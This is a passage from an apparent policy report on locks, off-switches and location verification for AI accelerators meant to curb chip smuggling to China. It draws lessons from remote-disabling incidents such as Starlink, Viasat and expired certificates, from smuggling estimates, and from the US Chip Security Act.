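The law gave opponents of the mandate a reason to keep the first smart gun out of every shop in the country. In 2014 a Maryland dealer planned to sell the Armatix iP1, a pistol that worked with a special watch, but gave up after receiving death threats. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore defeated the gun's lock with about $15 worth of magnets, and separately showed that radio interference could stop the rightful owner from firing. New Jersey repealed the mandate in 2019, before it took effect. The new law requires dealers to stock at least one approved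 personalised handgun once the state has a list of approved models.

Nobody can know how many people would have bought smart guns without the mandate, because the early products were expensive and unreliable. Unlike the smart gun mandate, the EU's immobiliser rule set a date that applied to every carmaker, so no company could delay the rule by keeping a product off the market. If a government promised to require chip locks as soon as somebody had demonstrated one, chipmakers that opposed the rule would have a reason not to develop them. A fixed date would avoid this, though it could force companies to sell locks that are not ready.

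### Is a chip smuggler a thief or an owner?

A smuggler of AI hardware, like a phone thief, makes money by reselling it. The buyer, like a console owner, keeps the device and can try to break the lock, so the lock reduces the smuggler's profit only if the buyer cannot break it cheaply.

A smuggler might spend $35,000 to obtain and deliver an accelerator and sell it for $45,000. If the buyer can unlock it for $5,000, the buyer will still pay $40,000 and the smuggler will make a profit. If unlocking costs $15,000, the buyer will pay only $30,000, which is less than the smuggler spent, and the trade stops. A lock can therefore stop the smuggling even if buyers can always defeat it, as long as defeating it costs more than the smuggler's profit margin.

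An unreliable lock can work in the same way. If one smuggled chip in four never runs, and nobody can tell beforehand which will fail, the buyer should pay no more than three-quarters of $45,000, or $33,750. The smuggler then loses money on each sale. But a buyer who values a working chip at $60,000 would pay up to $45,000 for one with a 75% chance of working, and the trade would continue. The immobiliser results fit this pattern, since the cars that professional thieves most wanted were the ones immobilisers protected least.

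The mining limit suggests that such an effect may not last long. Miners shared a financial interest in breaking the lock, and a few developers broke it for all of them. Buyers of smuggled accelerators could also share a bypass, particularly one that works in software. As Petrie argued, physical attacks should spread more slowly. The Xbox One break supports this because the method requires work on each console.

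A lock that worked only partly would still be valuable. If a country depends on smuggled chips and its stock doubles every ten months, the rate Epoch AI estimated for Nvidia's installed computing power, a lock that disabled half of those chips would set the country back by about ten months. Repeated delays of that size could matter in such a fast-changing field, but they would not help much if the country already had enough chips for the dangerous project it planned.

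None of these products has faced a publicly known attack by an adversary as rich as a state. The theft studies measure the average behaviour of many thieves, most of whom give up when a target becomes inconvenient, so they are weak evidence about one government determined to obtain 10,000 working chips. The console record measures time but not effort. A hundred specialists with a well-equipped laboratory might do the equivalent of twelve years of occasional hobbyist work in a few months, or they might find the lock almost as difficult as the hobbyists did. Console hackers tend to announce their successes and a state would not, so each lock may have been broken earlier than the date in the table.

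## When devices are disabled from a distance

A remotely operated lock can fail by letting the wrong person in, as a console lock can, or by stopping a device that should be working. Public reports describe both kinds of failure. None involves an AI chip, but a chip's off-switch would raise the same questions about who can use it and how to undo a mistake.

| Devices | Who could stop them | How the stop reached them | Could anyone undo it? |
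|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines stolen in Ukraine, 2022 | Probably the dealer | A remote command | Unknown |
| Starlink terminals in Ukraine, 2026 | SpaceX, using a Ukrainian list | The network refused unlisted terminals | Yes, by listing them |
| Cars in Austin, Texas, 2010 | Anyone with a dealership password | A command to a device in each car | Yes |
| Viasat modems, 2022 | Anyone in control of the management network | A command that overwrote data in each modem | Yes, but Viasat replaced many |
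| Oculus headsets, 2018 | Nobody had to act | A certificate expired | Yes, by a manual repair |
| Chromecasts, 2025 | Nobody had to act | A certificate expired | Yes, by an update |
| Newag trains, 2022 | Disputed | Allegedly, conditions written into the software | Yes |

A certificate is a signed file that confirms who owns a public key, and it is valid only until a set date.

### Stolen farm machines

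After Russian forces captured the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022, they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer, and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN that the thieves could not use any of the equipment there because someone had locked it remotely.

The evidence is thin because the other accounts retell CNN's, which relied on one unnamed Ukrainian businessman. The retellings also disagree about who locked the machines. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealer, while LADbible (2022) credits John Deere. *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) reports that the lock disabled only some of the equipment. LADbible reports that soldiers were trying to break the locks but does not report whether they succeeded.

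Someone tracked the machines by GPS to a village in Chechnya, so the thieves had evidently left the radio links working. That is probably why the remote command got through, but chip smugglers would know to stay offline.

### Starlink's list of permitted terminals

The blocking of Russian Starlink terminals in 2026 is much better documented, because both sides acknowledge it. Elon Musk's company SpaceX does not sell Starlink, its satellite internet service, to Russia, but Russian troops got terminals through other countries, and evidence of their use in Ukraine emerged as early as 2024. By January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers were fitting terminals to drones on a large scale, which let Russian forces attack supply lines farther behind the front.

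The Insider's *No connection* describes how Ukraine and SpaceX responded. They first blocked the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres per hour, as a drone would. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister announced a list of permitted terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. Soldiers registered their terminals through a military computer system, and civilians through public service centres or a government website. Sources date the cut-off from 1 to 5 February, probably because it happened in stages.

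The cut-off clearly disrupted Russian forces, but its overall military effect is harder to judge. The Insider reported that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week afterwards, its most successful offensive since 2023. A Ukrainian military source quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) reported fewer attacks in some areas. According to blue News, Russia's defence ministry angered pro-Russian war bloggers by saying that two weeks without the terminals had not made its drone units less effective. The Polish research centre OSW (2026) found that Russian communications had worsened but that Russian troops were still advancing in several places.

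SpaceX could always disconnect a terminal, but until 2026 it presumably lacked a reliable way to tell Russian terminals from the Ukrainian ones beside them. A chip authoriser would have the same problem with chips that shell companies had bought legally and passed on. A list of permitted users helps only if the people who keep it can detect false registrations.

Starlink also has an advantage that a chip authoriser would not have, because a terminal is useless without the satellites and its holder gains nothing by tampering with it. An accelerator can work without any outside service, so its lock has to be inside the chip.

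### Genuine commands from the wrong people

Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted the cars it sold with a device that could stop them from starting if the buyer fell behind on payments. In February 2010, customers began calling to say their cars would not start or their horns would not stop honking. The dealership at first suspected mechanical faults. Police later accused a 20-year-old former employee of disabling more than 100 cars over the internet (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*). Owners had to pay for tow trucks, and some lost wages because they could not get to work.

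The dealership had closed the man's account when it laid him off, but he allegedly got in with a colleague's password. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a report that he first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 customers with the device and worked through it alphabetically. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (The Register, 2010). One employee's password was apparently enough to disable any car on the list without a second person's approval.

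A far more capable attacker used the same approach against KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The attack came on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that intruders entered through a misconfigured gateway for remote staff, reached the part of the network that manages customers' equipment, and sent genuine management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect, and most of the affected modems dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

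A remote shutdown that engineers can reverse may still be permanent for many of the people affected. Viasat said that a factory reset would fully restore the modems, but it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March because that was often the quickest way to get customers back online. Its security chief, Mark Colaluca, later said that 40,000 to 45,000 modems were knocked offline and that thousands never resumed operation.

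Colaluca's account, in The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, also differs from the company's first report, in 2022, though in both the attackers used the company's own tools. Viasat had found no evidence that they used the normal modem update process, but Colaluca said they reached a server that delivered updates and used it to send destructive software. He also said Viasat still did not know how they had first got into the gateway.

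The intruders also flooded the network with requests, which kept modems from reconnecting. Someone who could not forge a chip licence might similarly flood the licence server until lawful users' licences expired.

The attack also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service. An authoriser that stopped a group of chips might likewise not know what relied on them, particularly if their owner rented them out.

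### When a certificate expires

On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working because a certificate had expired. Oculus had used the certificate to sign a library, a file of shared code that the headset's software needed. Companies have to replace such certificates from time to time, and normally do so before they expire (Sophos News, 2018).

Oculus could not send out a new certificate through its usual update system, because the expired one also blocked that system. Tom's Hardware's *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift* (2018) reports that the company posted a repair on its website early the next morning, and that owners whose software would not open had to download and install it themselves. Oculus gave $15 in store credit to everyone who had used a Rift since the start of February.

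Google had a similar failure on 9 March 2025 with two models of Chromecast, a small device that plays video or music sent from a phone. Cyber Security News traced it to the expiry of a ten-year certificate that Google had issued in March 2015. The certificate was part of the chain of signatures that a Chromecast used to prove it was genuine. Google began sending out a repair on 13 March and declared the problem fixed on the 17th (Google, 2025). Owners who had reset their devices to try to fix them had to wait for a new version of the phone app, which reached everyone on the 20th. One owner complained that Google's troubleshooting guide had told them to reset the device.

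Some owners managed to set up the device again by changing the date on their phone to before 9 March, although at least one of them still could not play anything. This suggests that the phone checked the certificate against its own clock. A chip licence with an expiry date would have the same weakness if the chip's owner could set the clock.

These are the closest parallels to a lapsed chip licence, since the devices stopped without anyone sending a command. Petrie's embedded lock might avoid this failure, because the public key wired into the chip has no expiry date. Attestation is more vulnerable to it. If an authoriser required an attestation before each renewal, and the maker's certificate behind those attestations expired, every chip of that generation would fail the check on the same day, then stop when its current licence ran out.

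Longer licences would give the authoriser more time to repair the mistake. Staggering certificate expiry dates across batches of chips would also help, because the maker would discover the problem when the first batch failed, before it affected the rest. Above all, the chip needs a way to accept a repair without relying on the expired certificate, which Google evidently had but Oculus did not.

### Hidden and feared switches

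In 2022 several Impuls trains run by Lower Silesian Railways in Poland would not start while an independent workshop, SPS, was servicing them. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who spent two months studying the trains' software. According to Naftemporiki's *Πολωνία*, the group reported that the software would lock a train if it stayed for days at certain workshops, including one still under construction, or if it contained a replacement part whose serial number the maker had not approved. The researchers also found a code that unlocked the trains, and got them running again.

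The maker, Newag, denies installing any such lock. Newag's president suggests in Railway Technology's *The story of the great Polish train hack* that a competitor may have interfered with the software. Newag (2025) also argues that it had no motive to cause faults, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business. This argument is weak, because 5% of a large manufacturer's business can still be worth protecting, but a possible motive doesn't prove that Newag installed a lock.

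The trains' recovery is good evidence that software was stopping them, but it does not show who wrote the code. A lawyer for SPS and Dragon Sector said in Gazeta Prawna's *Newag pozywa zespół, który zhakował oprogramowanie Impulsów. Jakie są zarzuty?* that trains had come back from Newag with altered software, and that the auditing firm Deloitte had overseen the copying that revealed this. If Deloitte's records confirm it, they are stronger evidence than either side's word. Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating unauthorised changes to several dozen trains. Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 11 million złoty in two courts, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026).

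A member of Dragon Sector said that Newag also seemed able to lock some trains remotely, which Newag calls practically impossible. Most of the alleged locks depended on where the train was and how long it had stood still, so they would not have needed a remote command. A buyer who searched only for a hidden radio link would have missed them. Similarly, inspectors looking for a secret off-switch in an AI chip would have to examine what its firmware does under unusual conditions.

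In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested a bus made by the Chinese company Yutong and found that the maker could reach its systems remotely for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory use this access to stop the bus. The tests did not find a hidden lock, and Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus this way.

There is even less direct evidence for European fears that the United States could switch off the F-35, an American fighter jet. Some politicians and commentators in countries that had bought the jet raised the question in 2025. The US office that manages the programme denied that any kill switch exists, and nobody has published evidence of one. Yet buyers depend on the United States for spare parts and software updates, so it could gradually ground their jets by withholding them. Anyone who controls a device's updates may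 be able to disable it, even if the maker never designed an off-switch.

### An off-switch in every home

Anderson and Fuloria (2010), computer scientists at Cambridge, warned about this kind of power in *Who controls the off switch?*, before most of these cases happened. Europe and the United States were about to install hundreds of millions of electricity meters that suppliers could switch off remotely. Suppliers mainly wanted the switch to move non-paying customers to a prepayment tariff without a court order or a home visit. Anderson and Fuloria argued that the switch would also let an attacker black out a country without touching its well-defended power stations.

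In their worst case, an attacker takes over the central computer, switches off every meter, and changes the keys so that the supplier cannot switch the meters back on. Electricians would have to bypass tens of millions of meters by hand, and replacing them would take years. The attacker might be a state, a terrorist group, climate activists, or a criminal such as a disgruntled former employee. A faulty software update could do similar damage. Technicians can repair 100 broken routers in a few hours, but they could not repair eight million meters that quickly.

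Their main safeguard was shared control, an idea taken from nuclear weapons. If one supplier lost its key, another could take over its customers' meters and restore the power. But a thief with the second supplier's key could take over the same meters, so they suggested requiring two companies, or a company and the regulator, to act together. They also proposed keeping a backup key offline in a vault and limiting takeovers to a few thousand a day.

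Other safeguards would give customers time to react. A meter would give 14 days' notice before switching to prepayment, so an attack would be obvious before anyone lost power. Customers who ran out of credit could press a button for a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours, enough for roughly two days in a British home. In a shortage, the supplier could raise the price tenfold for two hours instead of cutting anyone off. Anderson and Fuloria ruled out an unrestricted emergency "on" switch because criminals could use it to steal electricity. A chip lock has the same problem, because dishonest owners could also use any override meant to help legitimate ones.

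### Would the safeguards have worked?

The Viasat attack came closest to their worst case, because the attackers stopped the modems and made them hard to restart remotely. If the network had allowed only 1,000 disabling commands an hour, the attackers could have disabled about 750 modems in 45 minutes instead of tens of thousands. The limit would have to be somewhere the intruders could not change it, such as in separate equipment or in the modems themselves.

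A daily limit might have done less in Austin. The sabotage of 100 cars lasted up to a month, or about three cars a day, which could look normal for a dealer with 1,100 such customers. Advance notice would have worked better, because customers who had kept up their payments would have complained as soon as they received a warning, before their cars stopped. If the dealer had also required a second employee's approval, one borrowed password would not have been enough to disable a car.

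Daily limits can slow a rescue as well as an attack. Anderson and Fuloria imagined a supplier with four million customers. At 5,000 takeovers a day, another company would need 800 days to rescue them all. They wrote that the limit would apply "normally", so the regulator could presumably raise it in an emergency. It would be safer to limit only the commands that switch devices off, and let the authoriser restore devices as fast as it can.

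Advance notice can also help thieves. Two weeks' warning would have given the Melitopol thieves time to disconnect the machines' radios. A chip authoriser could act immediately once it confirms an owner's report of theft, and give notice in other cases.

The biggest difficulty is that limits and notice periods apply to commands, whereas a licensed chip stops when no renewal arrives. An attacker can therefore stop chips by disabling the authoriser's servers, without sending any command that a daily limit could block. The safeguards that still help are those that keep valid licences available: several independent signers, a backup key, and a reserve of licences like the meter's 20 kilowatt-hours. Embedded locks allow no such reserve, so they depend more on reliable signers and long licences.

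### Why the cases give no failure rate

Russian troops used Starlink for about two years without being cut off, and the remote lock on the farm machines may not have reached some of them. The cars, modems, headsets and Chromecasts stopped when they should have kept working, and so did the trains, if Dragon Sector is right. These cases include more wrongful stops than failures to stop, but that doesn't show that wrongful stops are more common in general.

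News reports favour unusual events. Suppose dealers correctly disable 10,000 cars in a year and wrongly disable ten, and newspapers report five cases of each kind. Half of the published cases would be failures, even though only about one in 1,000 disablements was a mistake. Failures to disable a device that should have been disabled are probably even harder to count, because a smuggler whose chips keep running has every reason to stay quiet, unlike a driver who can't get to work.

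About 9% of the Austin dealership's equipped cars stopped, but that figure measures the damage from one incident, not how likely such incidents are. To estimate that likelihood, researchers would need to know how many companies run similar systems, for how long, and how many had trouble that never became public.

A chip authoriser could collect this information from the start. It would have to record each refusal and missed renewal, whether the chip stopped, whether the stop was justified, and how long a lawful owner waited for service to return. Those records could show how often the system stopped honest users. To find out how often the system failed to stop smugglers, the authoriser would also need to test it with chips deliberately marked as stolen.

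## What AI chips carry today and what the law asks

AI chips on the market have no publicly known licence check or off-switch, but many can provide evidence of their approximate location. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that some foreign customers would have to run software that collects this evidence. The US Congress is close to passing a law that would require checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad.

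### Locating a chip by its reply time

A regulator cannot rely on satellite positioning to find a chip. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, GPS signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, and a dishonest owner can fake them. The usual proposal is instead to time how long the chip takes to reply to a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place.

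Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer 10 milliseconds after sending its question, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables seldom run straight and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of radio links could send the answer faster than fibre would carry it. A cautious regulator would therefore use a limit of 1,500 kilometres. Either limit is enough in this case, since even China's southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

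The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the chip's answer came back within about 1.4 milliseconds, including the time taken to sign it.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, because delay can only make a chip look farther away. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip might be in China or in the right building with a congested network connection. Regulators would have to treat chips that reply slowly as unconfirmed and investigate them in some other way.

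All of this assumes that nobody has copied the chip's secret key. With a copy, a device near the landmark could answer in the chip's place, whereas forwarding the questions to the real chip would add a detectable delay. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Distinguishing among a million chips would be much harder, and Clifford and colleagues found that a simpler fingerprint gave the same value on two different Nvidia cards.

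If each chip has its own key, a smuggler has to extract 10,000 keys to hide 10,000 chips. That would be a serious obstacle for a reseller, but a smuggler can avoid the work by letting the chips stop responding and risking that someone notices.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool for locating chips is called Fleet Intelligence. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (10 December 2025) reported that the company was testing it, first for its Blackwell accelerators, and was considering whether older chips could use it too. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Nvidia designed the software to help customers monitor the performance of large numbers of processors, and customers could choose whether to install it. The software needs no new hardware, because it uses the accelerators'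 existing confidential-computing features and the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country they are in.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It also said it would require the tool at some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. CBS News reported that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise customers who ignore it.

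Fleet Intelligence locates chips but does not disable them. If a cloud company in Malaysia sold its accelerators to a buyer in China, the buyer could presumably run them without the software, and they would work as well as before. Nvidia would notice that the chips had stopped reporting, which could prompt an inspection or lead Nvidia to refuse the cloud company's next order.

The tool has also weakened one of the industry's objections to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman who wants licences for AI chips, says Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to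 requests to confirm the remark, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

With 100,000 GPUs covered, location checks are almost certainly feasible when the customer cooperates. It is much less certain how well they would work against a customer trying to deceive Nvidia, because Nvidia has published no results from testing this.

### How many chips are smuggled

There is strong evidence that people smuggle large numbers of AI chips into China, but nobody knows how many. Marketplace (2025) cited a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips were circulating on China's black market. Transformer says that figure covers three months, and adds that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s.

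American prosecutions provide the most detailed evidence. The Justice Department's March 2026 case against three alleged smugglers involved chips worth $2.5 billion, according to a news report reposted by Slashdot. At $30,000 each, that would be about 83,000 accelerators, or fewer if the sum includes the servers around them. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee lists other allegations, including $160 million in exports and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips, and $510 million in diverted servers. These amounts cannot simply be added together, because some of the exports failed and the $510 million may be part of the $2.5 billion case.

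Government penalties are a poor guide to the scale of chip smuggling. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. But about 83% of that came from two cases that did not involve smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials accounted for $252 million, for shipping chip-making equipment, and Cadence Design Systems for $95 million, for transferring chip-design technology.

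Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, more than Fleet Intelligence covered two years later. Those chips would account for about 10% of China's capacity for training AI models and 6% of its capacity for running them. Higher estimates would raise these shares to 40% and 30%.

Epoch AI tried to narrow the range by estimating the total in two ways. One uses evidence of diversion, when chips leave the legal supply chain. The other uses evidence of resale, such as the number of brokers in China and how much each sells. The two estimates should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip normally goes through both stages. Epoch AI ran many simulations for each estimate, with different plausible values for the unknown quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted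 Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports the result that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

This is a sensible way to use incomplete evidence, but the two estimates are not fully independent. Both rely on indictments and investigative journalism, and Epoch AI notes that some of these sources cover both the diversion and resale of the same chips. If journalists mainly hear about the largest deals, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

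The US non-profit C4ADS (2026) instead traced particular purchases. It found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Its earlier search of several years of government records had found another $6.48 million of such purchases. Trade records from 2022 to 2025 showed $13.4 million of Nvidia processors moving through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia, including $8.7 million that one Hong Kong company traded in a single day. Together, these total less than $22 million, or roughly 700 chips at about $30,000 each.

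Investigators can individually document only a tiny fraction of the 140,000 chips estimated to have been smuggled in 2024. Smugglers may hide their purchases well, or the estimate may be much too high. The largest route that C4ADS describes runs through companies with hidden owners, whose purchase records are the least informative. One importer whose ownership it examined had bought $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under scrutiny in the United States.

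Nvidia said in October 2026 that the chip diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae. That is hard to reconcile with a single criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of chips, even if the prosecutors' figure turns out to be too high.

The uncertainty affects how much the United States could gain by stopping the trade. Suppose China's computing power doubles every ten months, the rate Epoch AI found for Nvidia's installed chips. If a third of China's total is smuggled, then without those chips China would be about six months behind its present position. If the share is 10%, it would be about six weeks behind.

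Location checks also miss Chinese companies that rent accelerators in other countries, because those chips are where they are supposed to be. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. On 17 November 2026 the department also announced plans to limit exports of advanced chips to the parts of Southeast Asia where Chinese companies have rented them, including Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

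### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require safeguards against the diversion of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which gave the sponsors the last approval they needed from congressional leaders. Eastland reported in Business Standard that negotiators had made minimal changes and that the defence package could appear within days. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

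The bill's Republican co-sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a detailed version for the House defence bill in June. Under that text, a "chip security mechanism" could be any of the following:

- regular audits or stock-checks at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from a US company, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation that all the chips are accounted for
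- location checks using timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Commerce Department finds can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination

The "attestations" in the bill are written assurances from companies, unrelated to the signed statements that chips produce. To give an attestation about its own data centres, a US company would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. That would suit a large American cloud company with data centres abroad better than a reseller.

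The Commerce Department could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers. It might accept a written statement from an American company in Japan, for example, but require timed replies from a new cloud company in Malaysia. The law could therefore take effect without any particular chip carrying a location tool.

Timed replies may be the best of the named options. According to Infobae, MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that they were the cheapest.

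Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, thought the firmware update for location checks might cost less than $1 million, Transformer reported. They also expected the system to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Shared among a million exported chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. The cost might be lower, because a demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

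Inspections cost more than remote signals, but inspectors can find things a signal would not reveal, such as an opened case or a server with its accelerators missing. It would make sense to combine the two by sending inspectors to sites where chips have stopped replying.

### Deadlines and loopholes

The June text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the first requirements. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

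| What the Commerce Department does | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Publishes proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Issues the final rule and requires a mechanism for exported chips | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| Reports on possible stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
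| May require the stronger mechanisms | Two years after completing that assessment | End of 2030 |

Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, criticises this schedule in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the first requirements and one year for the assessment of stronger ones. Rehman also objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which could give a dishonest company time to borrow or return chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection seems right, although the wording would not stop the department from ordering surprise visits.

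The June text of the bill is also weaker in other ways than the March committee text that Rehman quotes. Under the March text, the final rule had to require reports to the government whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries, but under the June text the rule "may include" such a requirement. This matters a great deal for timed replies, because their main sign of diversion is a missing or slow reply. If nobody has to report the unconfirmed chips, the government may never learn about them.

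The June text also allows, but doesn't require, the department to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. The secretary of commerce could waive the Act's requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, are inconsistent with national security, and leave a problem with foreign chips that other export powers cannot solve. The secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

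The requirements would apply to data-centre chips when a company exports them or transfers them abroad. They would not apply to chips in the United States, and chips already in a foreign data centre would apparently be exempt as long as they stayed with the same owner in the same country. The Commerce Department could not use the Act to require new hardware for location checks, so the checks would depend on keys and security features already in the chips.

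Judging by the budget, companies would probably do most of the checking. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. These employees would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could not do this and also visit many foreign data centres.

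### What the bill leaves out

The Act would not require an off-switch. The June text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside an approved area. This wording doesn't appear to ban such features, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

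The required study of stronger mechanisms could still help people designing locks. The Commerce Department would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, and assess whether they would affect performance or create new security flaws. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale, which is the most important unknown for locks on AI chips. The study would be much more valuable if the department paid independent teams to attack real chips instead of relying on manufacturers' opinions.

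The reports to Congress must also recommend whether to relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms. Supporters see relaxed controls as an advantage because the United States could sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia with less fear that the chips would end up in China. But the safeguard could encourage riskier deployments, as with nuclear locks in Europe, and a location check protects much less than a lock. It can show that a chip has disappeared, but by then the new owner may already be using it.

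Suppose the United States exports 100,000 chips to a region and smugglers divert 5% of them, or 5,000. If location checks reduced the share to 3% but also persuaded the government to approve exports of 200,000 chips, smugglers would obtain 6,000.

### Foster's plan for licences

Foster's planned 2027 bill would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before coming online, according to Infobae. He also co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which leaves out the licensing half of his 2025 plan.

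Foster's chances may improve in January. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Democrats had won control of Congress in the November elections, and that their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was poised to become speaker on 3 January. Jeffries supports the chip restrictions in the defence bill. Foster also expects political pressure on chip companies to continue after recent scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling, and says it complies with export law.

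However, people who support tracking chips may not support locking them. The kill-switch clause may be one reason the Chip Security Act faced so little opposition in committee. Transformer pointed out that location checks based on timed replies do not need a kill switch, but supporters of a licence bill could not say the same about licences.

Foster has not published the bill's text, so the most important details are unknown. The bill would have to specify who signs the licences, how long they last, and what happens to a hospital or company if a renewal does not arrive. It would also have to specify whether the requirement covers only exported chips, and whether it covers chips already in use. Some chips already in use could receive a firmware check like the offline licensing that CNAS and Petrie proposed.

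IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests how the two policies might fit together. Regulators would first use location data to choose which cases to investigate and to find missing chips. If chips later gained suitable controls, regulators could slow or lock the ones in prohibited places. A country that already ran landmark servers and kept a register of chips would have much of what it needed to decide which licences to renew.

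### What tracking data can reveal

Location records would make some kinds of diversion much easier to detect. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Journalists had to work this out from outside. With a complete register and regular replies, the Commerce Department could make the same comparison for every buyer and see which resellers' chips tend to go missing.

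But chips also stop replying for legitimate reasons. Suppose 100,000 chips are exported and smugglers divert 1,000 of them. All of the diverted chips stop replying, and so do 5% of the other 99,000, because their owners are repairing them, storing them or changing the network. The regulator then has 5,950 chips that don't reply, and only about 17% of them have been diverted.

The regulator can improve on this by looking for patterns. Accelerators usually break one at a time, while a smuggler may move hundreds from the same buyer in a single week. It could ask the owner for an explanation and send an inspector if the answer was unconvincing. These visits would also produce a count of diverted chips from a known total, which the existing estimates lack.

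That count could still be misleading if only cooperative companies took part. The 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence are not a random sample of Nvidia's chips, because owners could choose whether to install it before the new requirement. If only a small share of these GPUs disappeared, we would learn little about chips bought through shell companies.

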